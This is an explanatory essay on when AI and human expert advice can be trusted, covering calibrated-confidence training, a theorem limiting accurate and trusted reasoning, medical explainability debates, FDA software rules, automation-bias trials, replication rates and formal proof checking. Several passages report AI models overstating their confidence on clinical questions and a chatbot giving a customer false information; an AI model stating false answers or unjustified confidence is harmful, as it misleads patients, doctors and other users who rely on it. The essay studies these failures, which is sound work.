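A question may also have no right answer among the options. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) uses multiple-choice clinical questions from which the researchers removed the right answer, leaving "insufficient information" as the correct choice. GPT-4o chose it 38% of the time and the newer GPT-5 only 19%. Their stated confidence averaged 86% and 69%, so both overstated their reliability by about 50 percentage points. Picking the most plausible option makes some sense in an exam, where the right answer is almost always listed,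 but when a doctor asks a chatbot a question, the right answer may not be among the options.

One way around these problems is to have the model state its confidence and let ordinary software decide whether to show the answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training reward for this purpose:

reward = outcome − (stated confidence − outcome)².

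A right answer at 90% confidence scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. If the true probability of being right is p, the model gets its highest average score, p², by stating p. The model therefore scores higher both by being right more often and by stating its confidence honestly.

This reward is closely related to the penalties for errors. Those penalties are equivalent to giving 1 point for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for a mistake. Suppose the software shows the answer when the stated confidence q is at least t, and otherwise says "I don't know". Averaged over all values of t from 0 to 1, the score is 1 − (1 − q)²/2 for a right answer and 1/2 − q²/2 for a wrong one. This equals half the training reward plus a constant. Training on stated confidence therefore prepares a model for every threshold at once, so the user can choose the threshold later.

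A model's stated confidence still has to be accurate on the questions that users ask. Moon tested an external threshold based on each model's estimate of whether its own answer was correct, after adjusting those estimates using questions with known answers. At t = 0.5, this worked better than giving the models the option to reply "I abstain". At t = 0.75, the threshold did worse than that option when Moon adjusted the estimates using one set of trivia questions and tested the models on another. A hospital that adjusted a model's confidence using exam questions could have the same problem with real patients.

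### A theorem about accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that false answers are not inevitable, because a model can decline when it is uncertain. In one sense this is plainly true. A program that looked up a fixed list of checked facts, did sums with a calculator and declined everything else would never state a falsehood. But it would decline a great many questions that people can answer. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no system can avoid this cost entirely. Their result depends on strict definitions:

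- **Accurate:** the system never makes a false claim. It either solves a problem correctly or answers "don't know".
- **Trusted:** a group of people assume that the system is accurate. Their reasons don't matter, and they may be mistaken.
- **Human-level:** whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The theorem is that no system can be all three.

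The proof uses the problem of deciding whether a computer program halts on every input. A program that counts down from a given number to zero halts, and one that counts upwards without end does not. Turing proved that no program can decide this in every case. People can't either, so his result alone doesn't make an AI worse than people. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore construct a program, here called G, that people can judge and the AI cannot.

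The basic idea is that G consults the AI, called A, about G itself and then does the opposite of what A predicts. If A answers that G halts, G runs forever. If A answers anything else, G stops. This simple version works only if A always finishes and always gives the same answer. To avoid that restriction, the full version of G doesn't run A. It takes two inputs, a program P and a text T, where T is supposed to be a trace, meaning a step-by-step record, of A examining P. G then proceeds as follows:

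1. It checks every step of T. If T is not a genuine trace of A examining P, G stops.
2. If T ends with anything other than the verdict that P halts on every input, G stops.
3. If T ends with that verdict, G runs P with P and T as its inputs. It then returns the word "Not" followed by whatever P returned. (If P can't take such inputs, G stops.)

The proof has three parts.

**If A is accurate, G always halts.** Checking a finite trace takes finite time. The only step that might never finish is running P, and G does that only when A has concluded that P halts on every input.

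**If A is accurate, it never concludes that G halts.** Suppose it did, and call the trace of that run T*. When G receives its own code and T* as inputs, the trace is genuine and has the right verdict, so G runs G on the same inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. If this run ended, its output would equal itself with an extra "Not" in front, which is impossible. So the run never ends and A's verdict was false, which contradicts the assumption that A is accurate.

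People who trust A can prove that G always halts by assuming that A is accurate and applying the first part of the proof.

So people can solve a problem that A cannot. A can't answer that G fails to halt either, because that would be false. The argument also applies to an AI that answers partly at random, since one possible run with the wrong verdict would cause the contradiction.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other tasks. In one version, the question is whether a program will still be running after a fixed number of steps, such as a trillion. The program stops at once if A answers that it will still be running, and otherwise loops forever. An accurate A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly a trillion steps, while people who trust A have a short proof that the program will still be running. The limit therefore doesn't depend on programs that can run forever. Another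 version concerns whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful, which developers might well want an AI to answer about software.

### How much the theorem rules out

A cannot judge G because G is about A, and A need not be less intelligent than the people who can. A person who reasons well can face the same problem with a question such as "Will Anna answer 'no' to this question?" Anna is wrong whether she answers "yes" or "no". If she says nothing, the correct answer is "no", and everybody except Anna can give it.

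A could follow the same proof as the people and establish that G halts if A is accurate, but it can't state that G halts without that condition. People also have to assume that A is accurate to conclude that G halts, so they haven't proved more than A could. The definition of human-level reasoning still counts their conclusion as provably correct, and the theorem depends largely on that choice.

Adding the missing answer to A doesn't solve the problem, because it creates a new system, A′, and Panigrahy and Sharan can build a new program around A′ in the same way. A second AI could judge A's program correctly, but there would be another program it couldn't judge correctly, and the same is true of any system that combined the two.

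The theorem treats trust as the assumption that A makes no errors, which is much stronger than ordinary trust, since patients trust doctors who sometimes make mistakes. Someone who believed A was right 99.9% of the time could not complete the proof, because G may run any program that A has approved, and a single wrong approval could make G run forever.

A mathematical proof that A is accurate would give people the assumption they need to prove that G halts. So if an AI were accurate and could solve everything that people can prove, people could never prove that it was accurate. A developer could still prove that a narrower system never errs.

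Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their claim from an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Lucas and Penrose argued that people can see the truth of such statements, so human minds can do something that no machine can. A central objection is that people can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and they can't be certain that their own reasoning is sound either. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid the objection by making the assumption part of their theorem and calling it trust. They don't claim that people reason better than every possible AI.

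They also prove a version for systems that may sometimes be wrong. In this version A may answer at random, and they call A calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with some probability p, the program's actual chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. The same must hold for "does not halt". They then describe a program that runs A on the program's own code many times to find out whether A answers "halts" more than half the time. If so, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. There are four cases:

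| How often A answers "halts" | What the program does | Is A calibrated? |
|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Halts at most 1% of the time | No |
| Exactly half the time | Halts at most 10% of the time, because the comparison rarely ends | No |
| Less than half the time, but sometimes | Halts at least 99% of the time | No |
| Never | Halts at least 99% of the time | It can be |

So a calibrated A never answers "halts", although the program almost always does. This does extend the theorem, but it uses "calibrated" in an unusual sense, because the condition has to hold for every program. Ordinary calibration concerns averages, such as whether about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right, so an AI could misjudge this one program and still be almost perfectly calibrated over a million questions.

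The theorem therefore does not rule out most practical aims. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Lean's proof checker is useful because people can trust it within a narrow task, and nobody expects it to find the proofs. An AI that supplied a proof with each answer would not need general trust either, since people could check each answer. An AI that answered "don't know" about G would be handling its limits correctly.

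Self-reference is also rare in ordinary questions. Whether a patient has pneumonia does not depend on what the AI answers. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, speculatively, that programs which call an AI and act on its answer may become more common as AI systems become more general. Forecasts already have a mild form of the problem. If a navigation app predicts a traffic jam and enough drivers avoid the road, the jam doesn't happen. But forecasters can usually account for the drivers' response, because the drivers are not all trying to prove the forecast wrong.

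## What medicine asks of its experts

The demand that machines justify their advice is older than LLMs and came partly from medicine. In 1983 the computer scientist William Swartout described XPLAIN, a program for building medical advisers. He wanted programs to meet the expectations physicians have of a consultant. Physicians may ask whether the consultant considered some factor, or how much a finding mattered, and they expect an answer based on sound medical principles.

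His test case was digitalis, a heart drug that can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm if the dose is too high. An ordinary advisory program might contain the rule "if the patient's potassium is low, reduce the dose". It could report that it had applied the rule but not why the rule made sense, because the programmers knew the reason and had never entered it. XPLAIN stored the reason as two kinds of knowledge:

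- **Causes:** low potassium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, and so does digitalis.
- **Principles of treatment:** if a patient's condition adds to a danger that the drug also causes, give less of the drug.

XPLAIN derived its dosing rule and kept the derivation, so it could show a physician why the rule was reasonable. This is close to the explanation from first principles that Lenat and Marcus ask for.

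### What a physician has to show

Medicine checks its human experts in several ways, and none of them requires a derivation like XPLAIN's.

Physicians in the United States must first get a licence, which requires a medical degree, a pass in a three-step national examination, and at least a year of supervised practice. The licence covers the person, so nobody approves each later decision in advance.

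If a patient is harmed, a court asks whether the physician met the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same situation. A good decision can turn out badly, so the court looks at how the physician reached the decision as well as the result.

Physicians also need the patient's consent, so they have to give reasons. A 2015 UK Supreme Court case, brought by Nadine Montgomery, shows how much they must disclose. Montgomery was diabetic, which gave her a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't mention this because she thought it would lead Montgomery to choose a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was left severely disabled. The court held that patients are entitled to know about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant. Patients need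 to be told the risks and the alternatives, but not the underlying biochemistry.

Finally, physicians record what they found, concluded and did. A colleague can use the record to take over the patient's care, and a hospital committee or a court can examine it later. But because the physician writes the record, it may omit something that influenced the decision, as an LLM's chain of thought may.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

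In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine often can't meet a first-principles standard and doesn't need to. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, identify him as the leading figure on one side of the debate over opaque medical AI.

London takes his ideal of explanation from Aristotle. Someone with experience may know that chicken is good for patients, and a theorist may know that lean meat is healthy without knowing which meats are lean. Someone with a full science of medicine would know both, and could explain that chicken is healthy because it is lean. Structural engineers come close to this ideal, since they understand loads and materials well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand, but physicians mostly don't understand the body that well.

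Doctors have relied on treatments that they couldn't explain. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't discover how it relieves pain until 1971. For more than half a century, psychiatrists have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The evidence for both drugs is that patients who take them do better.

Treatments with good explanations have sometimes harmed people:

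- **Radical mastectomy.** Surgeons removed the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that taking out more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually found that less drastic operations worked as well.
- **High-dose chemotherapy for advanced breast cancer.** If chemotherapy kills cancer cells, more of it should kill more of them. The doses destroyed the patients' bone marrow, so doctors removed some beforehand and returned it afterwards. Trials found no gain in survival.
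- **Beta-carotene.** Researchers expected this vitamin supplement to prevent lung cancer in smokers and asbestos workers. They stopped a large trial early in 1996, when those taking it together with vitamin A had 28% more lung cancers and 17% more deaths than those taking a placebo.

London concludes that tested accuracy should come before explanation. He calls a blanket preference for programs that are easier to understand "a lethal prejudice", because a hospital that picks a less accurate program for that reason will miss diseases that the other program would have found.

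The cases are strong evidence against trusting an untested theory, but weaker evidence against asking for explanations in addition to tests, since the trials would have exposed the same mistakes either way. London also cited the repeated failure of drugs aimed at amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, as a sign that the theory behind them might be false. Since then, two drugs that clear amyloid have modestly slowed the disease in large trials, which weakens this example.

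Explaining why a drug works is also different from explaining why a particular patient should take it. A psychiatrist can't explain why lithium works, but can explain why a patient should take it, because the patient has bipolar disorder, resembles the people in the trials and has healthy kidneys. Blackman and Veerapen quote Chan's objection that a physician using an opaque program may not know which facts about the patient led to its advice. They reply that the physician can still compare the patient with the people in the program's training data. That comparison would show whether the data included few people of the patient's age, but not whether the program had misread a particular scan.

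London wants regulators to restrict each opaque program to the tasks it has passed tests on, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases. He doesn't think a good score alone is enough, so developers would test the program on data from varied places, compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it once it is in use. A program for detecting diabetic eye disease, cited by Blackman and Veerapen, shows why these checks are needed. It beat specialists during development, but couldn't grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

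These conditions suit a program that reads one kind of image. They are much harder to apply to a general AI, because nobody can run a trial for every question people might ask it. London's argument therefore supports relying on a narrow opaque program more than relying on a general chatbot, unless the chatbot's developers restrict it to tested uses.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

The best-known case for readable models concerns pneumonia. In the 1990s researchers trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. But a simpler model, which learned readable rules, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

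Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals therefore usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did better than average. The researchers suspected that the neural network had picked up the same pattern, along with others they couldn't see, so they decided not to use the network. In 2015 Rich Caruana and others returned to the problem with a model that people could read and edit, which allowed them to correct how it handled asthma.

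London answers that the prediction was right and that the mistake was in how people meant to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the asthma patients in the records died, compared with 10% of the other patients, but that 15% of the asthma patients would have died without intensive care. A model that puts their risk at 5% is correct about their risk under current practice but dangerously wrong as a guide to who can safely go home. Even a simple model could have learned the difference from records that included each patient's treatment. London recommends testing a model on the exact decision it will inform and using it only for that decision.

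This is a good answer, but someone has to notice that the two questions differ. Testing the model on more records wouldn't help, because asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. A trial that sent patients rated low-risk home would reveal the error, but might harm some of them. Reading the rule revealed the error without that risk, because anyone with medical training could see that the rule was absurd. A false rule that sounded plausible might have gone unnoticed.

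### The defence of readable models

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue against London that always preferring the more accurate program may itself be a "lethal prejudice", to use his phrase. A program's accuracy helps patients only if doctors act on its answers, and doctors often ignore programs they don't understand, especially after seeing them make a mistake.

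A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could matter. Suppose that doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. They follow an opaque program that is 95% accurate in half of cases, and a readable one that is 90% accurate in nine cases out of ten. If they are no better at choosing when to follow one program than the other, the results are

- opaque program: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%;
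- readable program: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%.

The less accurate program leads to slightly better decisions. But doctors might learn to trust the opaque program after good trials, which would reverse the result.

How much accuracy matters also depends on the job. In one study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, some pathologists wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves, so they didn't need it to be very accurate.

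Hatherley and colleagues don't think the problem can be solved by attaching an explanation to an opaque program afterwards. Such an explanation only approximates what the program did. A highlighted area on a breast scan, for example, gives a doctor who disagrees with the diagnosis little reason to change her mind. They also distinguish explaining a judgment from justifying it.

They add that it may often be unnecessary to choose between accuracy and readability. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones on data with meaningful categories, such as age and blood pressure, and can become more accurate because people can see what to fix. Caruana's readable model, for example, was about as accurate as the opaque methods in the same study.

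Blackman and Veerapen object that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. That is true, but the two may be equally accurate, and developers choose among the models they manage to build. If readable models are easier to correct, the most accurate model a team finds may be a readable one.

Hatherley and colleagues argue successfully against always preferring the more accurate program. They don't show that readable programs are better for patients, and they accept that it will often be unclear in advance which kind would help more. Patients' own views don't settle the question either. In a study with British citizens' juries, people valued explanations less in healthcare than elsewhere when getting an explanation meant accepting less accuracy.

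### The wider debate

Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They sort the arguments into nine themes:

| Theme | For requiring explanations | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Doctors have to interpret evidence for each patient | Good trials are more reliable than theories |
| Performance | Readable models may cope better with new patients | The requirement may exclude the most accurate model |
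| Consent | Patients should know which factors counted | Patients already consent to drugs that nobody can fully explain |
| Justice | People need reasons in order to appeal | Testers can check an opaque model for bias |
| Trust | Doctors and patients may reasonably want reasons | Careful development and good results are enough |
| Liability | Doctors can't defend following or rejecting advice they can't assess | The advice is only one part of their assessment |
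| Law | European data protection law requires explanations | The crucial wording isn't binding |
| Achievability | Simplified explanations can be genuine | Simplification leaves out too much |
| Discovery | Explanations may reveal unknown causes | People may mistake correlations for causes |

The review opposes a general requirement, as long as a doctor makes the final decision. It rejects opaque programs that decide alone, mainly because people need to be able to understand and appeal against decisions about them. Rueda, Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *"Just" Accuracy?*, argue that fairness demands explanations when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. This seems right to the extent that a patient refused an intensive care bed has a claim to reasons that a correctly diagnosed patient may not need.

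Some of the review's comparisons are less convincing. Blackman and Veerapen liken opaque programs to clinical guidelines, because about half of guideline recommendations rest only on expert opinion. But readers can often identify those recommendations and can question the experts. The review also notes that doctors routinely diagnose illnesses of unknown cause. In those cases the doctor can't explain the illness, but she can still describe the tests that ruled out other diseases. When she uses an opaque program, she can't explain how it arrived at its advice.

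### When American law exempts software

American law gives the physician's ability to check advice a practical role. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much software for diagnosis and treatment as a medical device, so its maker may need permission to sell it. According to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), the software industry feared that the FDA was about to regulate medical software broadly and pressed Congress to clarify the law. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, exempts decision software that meets four conditions:

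1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports or advises health professionals rather than patients.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

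The current interpretation is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January. It replaced a three-week-old version. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA issued the earlier version without asking for public comment, which they consider unusual for changes of that size.

The fourth condition sounds like Swartout's requirement, but the FDA interprets "basis" differently in its guidance. It recommends a plain-language description of the program's purpose, the information it needs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The method may be machine learning, and the description could include the program's logic. The program should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. The FDA says that seeing how the logic applied to the patient will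 help, but it doesn't ask makers to prove that a displayed reason produced the advice. Much of the recommended information is the evidence London wants physicians to have.

Small changes in a program's use can decide whether the FDA oversees it:

| Outside active oversight, if the other conditions hold | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a form of digitalis | Measures the potassium level from a laboratory signal |
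| Estimates the risk of future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | Predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for long-term back pain | Recommends care for sudden back pain after an injury |

Programs that support urgent decisions don't qualify because the physician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A program that gives only one recommendation fails the third condition, but since January the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules if only one option is medically appropriate. A program that reads X-rays is still a device, however well it explains its output.

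The exemption depends on what the software is for, and makers generally don't have to show that physicians using it catch its errors. The FDA says only that some makers may need to test usability, though it recognises the danger of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

### Whether explanations help doctors catch errors

The evidence on whether explanations protect against automation bias is not encouraging. In a 2023 trial, Jabbour and others showed 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly on their own. They then saw predictions from an AI model, some with an image marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

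| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations should have revealed that the models were biased, because they marked areas that had little to do with the illness. With the explanations, clinicians regained only about two of the eleven points they had lost, and even that could be due to chance. Blackman and Veerapen cite a 2024 study of radiologists by Yu and others, which similarly concluded that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones.

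Physicians can follow an LLM's advice even when it is wrong. In a small 2025 trial, Qazi and others gave 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group's advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. The trial measured the danger of bad advice but not the effect of explanations, because it didn't compare advice with and without reasons.

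A reason can also be accurate but irrelevant. *Beyond Explainability*, a student essay by Hackstadt from Santa Clara University, describes how IBM's Watson for Oncology suggested a chemotherapy drug meant for cancers that had reached the lymph nodes to treat a patient whose cancer had not. The program supported this with a study in which the drug worked. A doctor could catch the mistake by comparing the study's patients with her own, which is a more demanding check than confirming that a citation supports a claim.

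Physicians can also make worse decisions by ignoring good advice. Goh and others (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when given instructions that the researchers had written carefully. The physicians with access to GPT-4 could read its reasons and ask it questions, but apparently many didn't change their minds when they should have.

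Real emergency patients are a better test than written cases. Brodeur and others compared OpenAI's o1 with two experienced physicians on fewer than 80 patients at a Boston hospital. The model and both physicians had only the notes available on arrival. The model identified the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about two thirds of the patients, and each physician did so for about half. o1 has had several successors, so current models may do better. But in practice the physicians would also have examined the patients.

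The gap Hatherley and colleagues describe between accuracy and health appears in a 2025 study by Penda Health and OpenAI of nearly 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics in Nairobi. An LLM checked some clinicians' decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. These clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the LLM. Of the patients whom the researchers contacted later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

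## What science asks of its experts

Lenat and Marcus say that scientists already expect explanations to go back to first principles, with a source for every step. They give no evidence for this claim, which is only partly right.

A paper that reports an experiment normally has to contain four things:

- a description of the methods, detailed enough for another laboratory to repeat the work;
- the data, or at least a summary of them;
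- citations for the claims it takes from other work;
- an argument that leads from the results to the conclusion.

Scientists can take a great deal on trust. A biologist who measures a protein doesn't prove that her microscope works, derive the statistical test she uses or repeat the experiments she cites. A reader who asks "why?" about a cited claim has to go to another paper, which has citations of its own. Journals also generally assume that authors did the experiments they describe.

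Peer reviewers check only part of a paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line. In 2014 and 2021, the conference gave the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

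Descriptions of methods are often incomplete too. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which published its results in 2021, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The team couldn't plan any of them from the paper alone and had to ask the authors for details. For about a third of the experiments, the authors gave no help or never replied.

### Results that no single person can check

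Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that scientists need this trust no matter how careful they are. Suppose a cancer researcher has evidence that laetrile, an alleged cure, doesn't work. A layman has no such evidence, but he has good reason to think that the researcher is competent and has done the necessary work. His reason adds nothing to the case against laetrile, but Hardwig thinks it is still rational for him to believe her, even if he couldn't understand her evidence.

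Scientists, like laymen, rely on other experts for most of what they use, even within their own field. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors on how often a beam of high-energy light produces short-lived "charmed" particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data about 50 more. Five groups then examined over two million photographs, measured 300,000 promising events and found 47 of the kind they wanted. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of this analysis.

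Many of the paper's authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

According to Hardwig, either people can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the community knows it. In both cases, different people hold different parts of the full chain of reasons. A physicist who had to explain the whole chain down to first principles, as Lenat and Marcus ask of an AI, would soon have to refer the questioner to someone else.

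Scientific practice therefore requires less than Lenat and Marcus suggest. Someone should be able to give the grounds for a claim when another scientist challenges it, but most people who rely on the claim never ask for them. According to Hardwig, scientists repeat an experiment only if it is important and seems suspicious.

### How often the grounds hold up

Researchers have measured how well this works by checking citations and repeating experiments. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that compared citations with their sources. About 25% of the citations misrepresented the source, and about 12% did so seriously. The 2025 update, *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine* (Baethge and Jergas), covers 46 studies and about 32,000 citations. It reports an error rate of 17%, with about half the errors serious. It finds no clear improvement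 over time, so the lower rate probably reflects the wider set of studies rather than more careful authors.

Wu and colleagues' figure of about 30% unsupported statements for GPT-4o is not strictly comparable with the human figures, because they counted every statement in an answer, while the human figures cover only claims with a citation. But the human record is clearly far from perfect.

Some published papers cite references that don't exist. Practical Neurology reports on an audit in *The Lancet* that found the share of biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference rose sharply between 2023 and early 2026. Chatbots are a likely cause, given the dates, but the authors still put their names to the papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes researchers who conclude that verifying references is not a standard part of peer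 review. They want publishers to check references automatically before reviewers see a paper.

A replication repeats a study with new data to see whether the result appears again. In the largest recent project of this kind, Tyner and others (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. The samples were generally large enough to detect an effect of the original size. About 55% of the claims were replicated, or 49% if every paper counts equally. A replication project in cancer biology completed 50 of its 193 planned experiments. Where the original study had found an effect, the replication's effect was typically 85% smaller.

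A failed replication doesn't prove that the original result was false, since the second team may have made a mistake or worked under different conditions. The rates also vary by field, and we can infer little about physics from them. But all these papers had passed peer review with methods, citations and an argument, and a reader who followed all the reasoning would often have missed the problem. Repeating the experiment revealed it, much as trials revealed that some well-explained medical treatments did harm.

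### Choosing whom to believe

A person outside a field can't assess most of an expert's reasons but may have to choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that such a person can use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- how other experts rate them, including their formal qualifications;
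- their interests and biases;
- their track records.

Even arguments that a novice can't follow may help a little in choosing between experts. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more. But Goldman warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show that someone is a skilled debater or a well-coached witness. The warning applies more strongly to LLMs, which can reply fluently to almost any objection, whether or not the reply is correct.

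The value of agreement depends on whether the experts reached their views separately. Suppose that two experts are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that a novice starts with no opinion. If one expert says yes, the probability that the answer is yes is 80%. If the other independently agrees, it rises to

0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%.

If the second expert repeats whatever the first one says, her agreement leaves the probability at 80%. Goldman gives the examples of a guru with devoted followers and a rumour that many people pass on. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that the principle behind these examples does not always hold. If the followers chose their guru carefully, for instance, their number is some evidence that he is worth listening to.

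Track records are often easier to use, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only an expert could make. For example, anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the date an astronomer calculated.

Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the University of Michigan, apply a similar list to chatbots. They build on work by Ross, who argues that good grounds for trusting an expert can take the place of understanding the expert's reasoning. They identify six such grounds and find that generative AI lacks most of them:

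| Ground for trust | What supports it for a human expert | What Carson and colleagues find for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and ability | Training and experience in the field | Good exam results, but developers keep the training data secret |
| Past performance | Court records, complaints, years in practice | Little information about success in everyday use |
| Institutions | Degrees and licences, which a profession may revoke | Technical standards, but no body that certifies expertise in a field |
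| Professional conduct | A duty to act for the client and disclose conflicts of interest | No such duty, and a developer's interests may compete with the user's |
| Community | Recommendations and ratings from other clients | Hardly any shared reputation |
| Explainability | Reasons that make sense to a layperson | Answers from a system that can't reliably tell what it doesn't know |

Parts of the last column are too pessimistic or out of date. Public rankings based on users' votes already existed in 2025, and some newer models judge their own confidence about as well as the human tester in *ConfidenceBench* did. The gaps in institutions and conduct are harder to dismiss. A doctor who gives negligent advice can lose her licence, while developers warn users not to rely on a chatbot for medical decisions. Companies are sometimes legally responsible for what their chatbots say, however, as in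 the case Carson and colleagues mention of an airline whose chatbot gave a customer false information.

They also consider asking several chatbots the same question, which corresponds to Goldman's evidence from agreement. They object that most of the major systems learned from similar English-language material, so the chatbots may agree because they share the same gaps.

### A proof too long to referee

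Mathematics might seem an exception, because a reader can in principle check every step of a proof without trusting anybody. The proof of the Kepler conjecture was a test of this. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%, of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof he had completed with his student Samuel Ferguson.

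Balls can be arranged in infinitely many ways, so Hales first showed that any counterexample would have to contain at least one of a few thousand local patterns. He then used computer calculations to rule them out. The proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. After several years they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't certify it, because they had no way to check all the calculations. One of the editors, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy to devote to the problem". The journal published the proof anyway in 2005.

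Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so in 2003 he started a project called Flyspeck to write the whole proof in a formal language that a proof checker could verify. He and more than twenty collaborators finished in August 2014. Verifying one set of inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time.

No person can survey that proof either. But the core of HOL Light, the main proof checker they used, is a few hundred lines long, so people can read it. They can also read the formal statement of the theorem. The original calculations came from programs written specially for this problem, where a mistake could have gone unnoticed. A general proof checker has also handled many other proofs, which gives it the kind of track record Goldman recommends.

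The formal proof still requires some trust, because the team verified one part of it in another checker, Isabelle, and translated that part's conclusion into HOL Light by hand. The team had also reorganised the argument, so the formal proof establishes the theorem but doesn't show that the proof the referees read was correct. Hales and others published a list of errors in the original proof in 2010, though none was fatal.

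Mathematicians were thus willing to publish a proof based on expert testimony, but kept looking for something better. They seem prepared to trust reasoning that nobody can follow as a whole if a simple program can check each step and other people can read and rerun that program. Lean now checks AI-written proofs this way. Most of science has no such program, because somebody has to judge whether the experiment was a good test of the claim.

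### Research that agents could carry out but not judge

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could meet the standard of a good machine learning conference paper. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving a different kind of data than before. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own use and further credit for experiments.

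The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce every result. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. In these respects, the basis for the agents' conclusions was easier to trace than in most of the cancer papers.

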